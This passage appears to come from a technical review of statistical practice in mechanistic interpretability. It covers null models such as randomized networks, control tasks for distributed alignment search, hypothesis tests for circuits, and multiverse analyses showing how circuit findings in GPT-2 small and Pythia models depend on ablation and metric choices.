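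One extreme case is a Pythia-31M task that compares "What the young man did was", which should lead to "make", with "What the young man ate was", which should lead to "for". Probing scored 4.30 on the real task and 8.26 after the control score was subtracted. The score for swapping the whole activation, which involves no search for a direction, rose almost as much, from 4.12 to 7.92. The likely cause is the choice of control words. "Give" is a verb like "make", so it fits after "did was" much better than "dog" does. If the control task pairs "did" with "dog", an effective patch will push the odds away from the control answer, making the control score negative, so subtracting it raises the result.

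Counting negative control effects as zero would prevent this. Probing would then score at most 3.42 and DAS at most 2.48, but the published averages don't show which would score higher. Using several pairs of control words with the same part of speech would also help.

Selectivity doesn't measure how much of an effect is genuine. In the control task, DAS learns a new direction for "dog" and "give", whereas a probe learns only to separate the two groups of prompts, so its direction should be the same in both tasks. A high control score shows that DAS could have produced a large effect without a learned mechanism, but not that the direction it found for the real answers works without one.

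The control task can also help check claims about location. DAS can succeed on it only at sites where the two prompts differ, so a map of control effects would also have hot spots, showing where the distinction is available. If the map for the real answers had the same shape, it would be weak evidence of where the model uses the distinction to choose a verb or pronoun.

### DAS on untrained networks

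Arora and colleagues also found effects with DAS in Pythia-1B before any training, when the model could not have learned the tasks. This agrees with the earlier paper *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). The "dog" and "give" labels come from that paper.

Wu and colleagues studied how Alpaca-7B judges whether a price lies between two limits. They used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. At one site, 83% of the swaps produced the intended answer, compared with 53% with random directions. They then ran the same search on the first layer of an untrained network with the same architecture. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%, so even the best of these swaps did little more than push the model towards "yes" or "no" in general.

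Accuracy in the untrained network fell to 0% on every robustness check, whereas in Alpaca a direction trained on one price range scored 95% on another. This is good evidence that the two results differ in kind. Accuracy also fell to 0% when Wu and colleagues moved the direction to an untrained network with a different random seed, but that test is less informative. A direction from one trained network would not normally work in another either, because each arranges its activations differently.

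The more flexible a search is, the harder it is to rule out the search itself as the source of a match. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear map in DAS with a neural network that can transform activations nonlinearly. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. In practice, they also found matches in networks that do not solve the task, reaching 100% interchange accuracy on IOI in untrained Pythia models. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but their most complex map worked almost perfectly at every checkpoint.

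A localization result also disappeared with the flexible map. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in the first two, which suggested that the relevant variables were in the earlier layers. The non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate in all three. Linear maps may still locate variables better if later layers mostly read information linearly. They also distinguished better between models, since on IOI they approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained one. But a location found with linear maps depends on an assumption about how the network encodes information, which a paper should state.

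### Dead salmons in language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the fish in the brain scanner, argues that such findings are common enough to require routine testing. Its opening example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over tokens. They then found each layer's principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and correlated every component with whether the review was positive or negative.

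Some combinations of layer and component showed weak correlations that were significant at p < 0.05. If these were coloured in on a grid, a reader could mistake the result for a map of where the model represents sentiment. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests that would remove these correlations. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment with some success.

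The paper's appendix covers the harder cases, which a correction would not remove. It trains probes on the layers of a trained model and of 100 randomized versions, and calculates the p-value with the formula above:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Large effects in every layer | No layer significantly better |
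| Parts of speech, BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only middle layers significantly better, with much smaller effects |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | About 100 standard deviations above guessing at the embeddings | About 25 standard deviations above by the final layers |

Comparing the results with a null model locates part-of-speech information more specifically than the original analysis did. The other layers contain this information too, but much of it was already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The trained model's advantage over a randomized one better measures what its layers add.

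Despite the sentiment result, BERT's layers may add something. The advantage over the randomized networks grew towards the later layers, and a probe trained on more than 1,000 sentences might have detected it.

The places result shows why a large number of standard deviations can mislead. The randomized versions kept the trained embeddings, and a probe on those embeddings alone could explain about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. That small difference is 25 standard deviations partly because the randomized networks are so similar to one another.

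### What a null cannot fix

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings. Selection bias and uncorrected tests belong here.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted form fits poorly. A small circuit would be a poor explanation of a behaviour that uses the whole model.
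- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between quantity and claim: the number measures something other than what the claim is about. An example is using the success of a probe as evidence that the model computes what the probe predicts.

The film review map has both estimation error and a mismatch. Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models can expose many mismatches, but neither resolves non-identifiability.

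The paper illustrates this with a system in which components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output correct, so A alone looks like the circuit. Likewise, setting A to 0 makes B alone look like the circuit. Both circuits would easily outperform a randomized network, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because they are the same size. A further intervention can distinguish them from the full circuit. If the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B cannot reproduce. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone, leaving the circuit that contains both.

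### Testing circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed the closest earlier version of this approach for circuits. They turned the properties of an ideal circuit into five tests, each with its own null hypothesis:

| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the circuit must |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Not reject it |
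| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection has a larger effect than removing a useless one in more than 90% of comparisons | Not reject it for any connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Reject it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Reject it |

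The minimality test needs examples of useless connections. Shi and colleagues created them by adding random paths to the circuit and assuming that these paths contribute nothing.

They tested six published circuits. Two were synthetic, in small transformers compiled from known programs. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit completes variable names in the documentation of Python code. Both came from small transformers. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits came from GPT-2 small. The three strictest tests gave these results:

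| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes these tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so small samples make passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit scores above the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half of the prompts and 3 below it on the rest passes. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

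On the sufficiency test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because if a task needs 26 particular connections, a random circuit that includes each with a probability of 90% will contain all 26 only about 6% of the time.

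The result for partial necessity depended on where the random circuits came from. All four non-synthetic circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing all the model's activations with those from corrupted prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern among the IOI heads. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

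Some studies still compare circuits with random ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses random sets, but draws them from the same layers as the heads it names. In one test, the model's margin started at 0.55 and fell by 0.28 when only the named heads were kept. It fell by 0.65 when only the random heads were kept, about as much as the 0.69 drop from keeping no heads. A claim about particular heads needs this matching, because otherwise the named heads might do better merely because they are in a useful layer. The study also chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, so selection bias cannot explain the difference.

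*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a guarantee of minimality instead of a comparison with random connections. Its exhaustive algorithm removes components until removing any one of the rest would make the circuit fail a chosen faithfulness test. A smaller circuit with different components might also pass that test.

### Is a random network too weak a null?

A network with random weights usually cannot perform the task, so a result that beats it may show only that training matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls removing these artifacts "a low bar". The objection is especially strong for ordinary activation patching, which has no trained direction that could create an effect. An untrained model has almost no preference between Mary and John, so a patch has almost no logit difference to restore, and nearly any site with an effect in a trained model would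 pass the test.

The test is harder to pass for methods that learn from activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomized versions of them. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and randomized models, especially larger ones. When each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, scores fell to about chance, so keeping the same embedding for each token was probably enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

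"Random weights" can also mean several things. Heap and colleagues tested both the model's weights from before training and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, the latter with and without the trained embeddings. The versions that matched the trained weights' scale generally resembled the trained model more closely, so they were stricter nulls. The range of tokens that features responded to did distinguish the trained models from the randomized ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in randomized models they still responded to only one or a few.

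Stronger nulls preserve more of what could explain the result without the proposed mechanism:

- Randomizing one block of layers leaves the rest of the trained model in place, so it tests the contribution of that block.
- A partly trained checkpoint shows whether the effect existed before the model learned the task.
- Networks trained on other tasks show whether the effect is specific to this one. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses them alongside untrained networks to study models that solve differential equations. Shuffling the data was too weak a test there, because it destroyed the smoothness of the solutions and every concept passed.
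- Matched examples rule out simple properties of the input. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares probes for word categories with probes for random sets of tokens of similar frequency, length and vector size.

The choice of null model can change how impressive a result looks. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, then tests whether changing one variable in the IOI circuit flips the answer as predicted. It did for 93% of pairs in the condensed circuit, 3% with a random set of connections of the same size, 73.5% with a matched circuit from a model without the extra training, and 64.5% in the full unmodified model. Comparison with the random set shows that the connections matter, but the 73.5% is the relevant baseline for the effect of the extra training.

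A well-chosen null can still mislead if the researcher draws it only once. In Pythia-1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed random attention heads matched by layer to the heads under study. The outcome measure rose from 4.05% in the intact model to 36.05% after the first random removal, which suggested that removing almost any heads in those layers would have a large effect. Eight more draws averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. In OLMo-1B, the draws differed by only about one percentage point, so one draw would have been enough.

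## Repeating the analysis under other defensible choices

A comparison with a null model still tests only one way of doing the analysis. Another team might reasonably have corrupted the prompts differently or chosen another metric, and placed the behaviour somewhere else. Multiverse analysis measures how often this would happen. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination, called a specification, and reports how many specifications support the conclusion.

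Psychologists introduced this method in 2016. Brain imaging researchers had a similar concern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an influential study in which research groups got different results from the same dataset and question. In interpretability, the first evidence came from studies that changed one or two choices at a time.

### Changing how the prompt is corrupted

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with token replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they restored MLP layers at the last subject token, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise. With token replacement, the peak hardly stood out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

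On the IOI task, the corruption also changed which attention heads passed their two-standard-deviation rule. The table shows how many heads they detected in each main class of the circuit:

| Corruption and metric | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
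| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Token replacement, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

With probability as the metric, each corruption gave six heads, but the two sets can share at most four. Reporting only the number of heads would hide this difference.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they offer one head as tentative evidence. Head 10 in layer 0 normally helps with the task by attending from the second occurrence of a name to the first. Under noise it appeared to harm performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, probably because it reads the noisy embeddings directly. This is a good reason to prefer token replacement for IOI. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result, so no fixed correction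 can convert results from one corruption to the other.

### Six choices in testing a circuit

Testing a whole circuit involves more choices than patching one site. The researcher ablates part of the model, which means replacing its activations so that they no longer carry the relevant information, and checks how well the rest performs. Miller and colleagues describe such a test by six choices:

1. Granularity: whether the units are whole attention heads, the separate inputs to each head, individual neurons or learned features.
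2. Component type: whether to ablate a unit's whole output, a single connection (edge) or a complete path from input to output.
3. Value: whether the replacement is zero, noise, an average over a dataset or an activation from another prompt. Using another prompt's activation is called resampling.
4. Token positions: whether to treat all positions alike or follow the positions that the circuit specifies.
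5. Direction: whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one.
6. Set: whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

The options Miller and colleagues list give 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations, before any choice of metric or prompts. Some of these are impractical, but when they compared seven published studies, they found that no two used the same combination.

They then varied the test of the IOI circuit. The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, at the positions that the circuit specifies. Other choices moved the score in these directions:

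| Change to the test | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so the test that best matches their hypothesis ablates edges at those positions. The median score on that test was well above 100%, compared with the published 87%, so the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did.

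Bayat Makou and colleagues found an even larger difference between testing edges and testing components. They took the edges shared by all five of their conditions and ran one test that kept only those edges and another that kept every outgoing connection of the components those edges came from. Accuracy was higher in the second test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A paper that lists a few edges but tests whole components can therefore make a very incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

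The score that represents total failure also depends on how activations are replaced. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all the activations with averages left the model at about 33%, the accuracy of guessing. Resampling all of them left it at 0%, because the new activations came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This does not refute its discoverers' claim, because they were looking for where recall happens rather than for a complete circuit.

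Sometimes two tests disagree because they measure different things. Zero ablation removes information that all the prompts share, including that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation and resampling largely preserve it. Miller and colleagues show the effect of this difference in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of preceding letters that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt, so the edge is unnecessary under resampling but essential under zero ablation.

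An earlier comparison of three circuit discovery algorithms counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, although all three used or approximated resampling, so they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is correct under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges directly, all three recovered it perfectly.

Settings within a single discovery method matter too, as Méloux and colleagues found when they switched between the mean and the median.

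### How to run a multiverse analysis

Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter. A multiverse analysis covers them in five steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough for a program to decide whether each result supports it.
2. List the choices and their options, with a reason for each option, before seeing the results.
3. Remove combinations that answer a different question.
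4. Run the rest and record any that fail to produce a result.
5. Report the share that supports each conclusion, overall and for each option.

The factual recall experiment in the discussion of scales is a multiverse of four specifications. The ratios of the last subject token's effect to the middle tokens' effect were 4.33, 1.22, 1.74 and 0.77. The last token has the larger effect in three of the four specifications, but its effect is at least twice as large in only one. A researcher who words the claim after seeing the results can therefore raise the share of specifications that support it.

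When a claim has several possible answers, the flip rate is a useful summary. It is the share of all pairs of specifications that reach different conclusions. With many specifications, it is approximately:

Flip rate = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

Each p is the share of specifications that reach one of the conclusions. If 90% reach one conclusion and 10% reach another, the flip rate is 18%. An even split gives 50% with two conclusions and 67% with three, so flip rates are hard to compare between claims with different numbers of possible conclusions.

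For a circuit, a researcher can calculate the share of configurations in which each edge appears. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this, then sorts the edges into a stable core, edges that depend on the configuration, and noise. Unlike a single flip rate, this shows which parts of the circuit are in doubt. The paper tests the approach only on short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

The share of analyses that include an edge or support a claim is not the probability that the edge or claim is correct. *CIRCUS* notes that its edge frequencies depend on which configurations are chosen. Adding five nearly identical metrics to a multiverse analysis would give their shared conclusion more weight without adding much evidence.

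### A multiverse of 15,840 specifications

A much larger multiverse analysis appeared in August 2026. It examined whether circuit discovery could supply evidence for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions. The question was whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they studied the same model with the same software but made different defensible choices.

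The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. It combined options for seven analytic choices, including the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. A computer program used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a statement about its size and the layers involved. The study's plan was publicly registered before the main runs.

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. They placed the circuit as follows:

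- early layers: 47.9%
- middle layers: 8.5%
- late layers: 43.6%

Two specifications picked at random would give different answers about the layers 57% of the time, since 1 − (0.479² + 0.085² + 0.436²) = 0.573. The full statements differed more often because they also included circuit size, and the most common one accounted for only 41.1% of the specifications.

The study's three main flip rates differ in what they compare:

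| Part of the statement compared | Pairs included | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole statement | All pairs | 73.2% |
| Whole statement | Pairs with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Everything except circuit size | Pairs with the same circuit size | 27.1% |

The evaluation metric was the most influential of the seven choices, but holding it constant removed less than a fifth of the disagreement. Agreeing on one metric across the field would therefore not be enough to make these statements reproducible.

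Circuit size had a larger influence, but it was an outcome of the analysis, set by a threshold rule, rather than one of the seven choices. The 27.1% is more relevant to a claim about location than the 73.2%, because two analysts could agree on the layers and still count as disagreeing if their circuits differed in size.

### What the pooled figures hide

Even the 27.1% is an average of very different results. The study also reports flip rates separately for each size, for both the discovered circuits and random circuits:

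| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits with 10 edges and circuits with 10,000 edges account for 89% of same-size pairs, so the pooled flip rate is mostly an average of 45% for the 10-edge circuits and zero for the 10,000-edge circuits. Among circuits with at most 2,000 edges, same-size pairs disagreed about 45% of the time.

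The perfect agreement among the largest circuits is not very reassuring. By a common way of counting, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, so a circuit of 10,000 edges contains almost a third of them. Circuits that large can easily lead to the same broad statement about layers, but they hardly localize the behaviour.

Up to 200 edges, discovered circuits agreed more often than random circuits did, so the discovery methods found some common structure despite the high flip rates. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits agreed more often, because large random samples of edges nearly always contain the same mix of layers and so lead to the same statement every time. This doesn't show that the discovery methods performed worse than chance. Agreement alone is a poor measure of quality, because a procedure that ignores the model's behaviour can achieve it.

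Missing results are a more serious weakness. The study discarded 52.3% of its specifications because they produced no statement, and it lost more of them with some metrics than with others. Uneven losses can change a flip rate substantially. Suppose 1,000 specifications with metric A all point to early layers, and 1,000 with metric B all point to late layers. The flip rate is 50%. If 800 of the specifications with metric B fail, it falls to 28%, although the two metrics still disagree completely. Other patterns of failure could raise the rate. The study followed its registered rule and reported the losses, but its percentages describe only the specifications that produced a statement, not the full set of defensible analyses.

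The study also covers only one model and one task. Its options came from one software library, so it omitted some defensible methods, and one of the library's seven discovery objectives did not run on the library's standard task. A preregistered replication on Pythia-160M, with 924 planned runs and set criteria for success, had not yet been run. Until there are results from other models, the high flip rates are good evidence that the IOI circuits found in GPT-2 small depend on the choice of analysis, but weak evidence of how large the problem is elsewhere.

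### Different circuits, same computation

Disagreement between circuits may matter less than it seems if the circuits carry out the same computation. The best evidence for this comes from the token-frequency experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, in which circuits from different frequency bands also worked on one another's inputs.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits were extracted three times for each band, using new data each time. Only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Across the five models, however, a circuit tested on another extraction's data kept 99% to 102% of its average accuracy. Edges found in only one band also improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band.

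Swapping activations gave similar results. In models with at least 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final token with the one from a prompt in another frequency band. These models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

They also repeated parts of the analysis with other thresholds and a different discovery method. Moving to the next stricter or looser threshold changed the circuits' size by a factor of two to three, but changed the 81% to 97% figures by at most 5.5 points. The different discovery method selected quite different edges, but its circuits were never more than 4.6 points more accurate on their own band than on the others.

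The ablation method mattered more. Under resampling, edges specific to a band had a small but significant advantage on that band in all five models. The advantage was not significant when activations were replaced with zeros or averages instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to resampling, but zero ablation left most of the larger models' circuits near zero accuracy, where a small advantage would be hard to detect. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the advantage was at most 0.03 in accuracy.

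Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) present a more extreme case in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

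Because the penalty pushes the search towards unusual alternatives, this experiment shows that very different circuits exist but does not show that ordinary methods often find them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same kind of ambiguity in small networks, where several circuits can reproduce a behaviour without error.

### Do the circuits succeed on the same prompts?

The August multiverse study tested this objection on its own circuits. If they were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether they had answered a prompt correctly 60.3% of the time. But two circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance, so the study also calculated Cohen's kappa:

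Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.015, which implies a chance agreement of about 59.7%. Knowing which prompts one circuit answered correctly barely helped predict which ones another would. The study concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This reply is weaker than it appears, because many of the circuits could barely do the task, and a circuit that only guesses is not an alternative implementation of IOI. Average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. By contrast, in the four larger Pythia models, every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

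Kappa never exceeded 0.047 at any size, so poor circuits don't fully explain the low values. But when circuits are 95% accurate, kappa depends almost entirely on which few prompts they get wrong. Two circuits could use the same mechanism but fail on different prompts because each ablation disrupts them differently. A better test would be to repeat the transfer and swapping experiments using only accurate circuits.

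The same caution applies to one result from Bayat Makou and colleagues. In models with at least 160 million parameters, their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracies on their own bands ranged from 88% to 96%. At those accuracies, circuits with independent errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, so the raw agreement is little evidence that the circuits use the same computation. The transfer and swapping experiments are much more convincing, as is the control task with two different rules, where edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

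Neither side of this dispute supports a claim about location. If an early-layer circuit and a late-layer circuit carry out the same computation equally well, a researcher could defend a claim about what the model computes, but not a claim that the computation happens in the early layers.

A more defensible location would be the part that most circuits have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that widely shared edges recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance. But this approach may not always work. Chen and colleagues found an IOI circuit with only three edges, and their search could still find other good circuits after they excluded any one of the three. Researchers therefore need to test whether a common core is necessary, because the fact that edges recur doesn't show that they are.

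### What a report should contain

A full multiverse analysis takes a lot of compute when every specification needs a new circuit search. In ordinary activation patching, many specifications add almost no compute, because researchers can change the metric, average or threshold by recalculating from stored outputs. A new corruption or window does require new runs. With two corruptions, three metrics, a choice between mean and median, and three thresholds, a researcher can compare 36 specifications using two sets of patching runs.

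Readers can do the same if the report contains:

- **The effect table.** It should have one row for each prompt pair and site, including sites with no apparent effect. Each row needs the logits and probabilities of both answers in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, so that readers can change the scale. Even the 72,000 rows of Zhang and Nanda's sweep over heads would be small enough to publish with a paper. KL divergence also needs the full output distributions, or a column of precomputed values.
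- **The formula, in order of operations.** "The best layer's average effect" is ambiguous. "The mean over prompts at each layer and position, then the maximum over positions, then the mean over layers" is not. The formula should also say where any normalization, clipping or absolute value comes in.
- **The number of sites searched.** This includes every layer, position, head and direction that could have been the reported one, as well as any settings that the researcher tried and abandoned.
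- **The selection data.** The report should identify which prompts the researcher used to train directions, choose sites and set thresholds, and which they kept for the final measurement. It should also label each prompt's template.
- **The null model.** Readers need to know what it removes and what it preserves, how many times the researcher drew it, and the full set of null results after the same selection and aggregation.
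- **The share of specifications that agree.** The report should list the options, explain any exclusions, and give the number of failures for each option. Results for circuits should also be separated by size.

Suppose a researcher reports that one of 144 heads has the largest effect on a task. They chose the head using 250 prompts. On 250 other prompts from new templates, it raised the logit difference by 1.2, with a standard error of 0.1. It also ranked first in 29 of the 36 specifications, including all 18 that used token replacement but only 11 of the 18 that used Gaussian noise. This breakdown is more useful than the overall agreement of 81%. The researcher can claim that the head ranks first under token replacement, and investigate what noise changes before making a broader claim.
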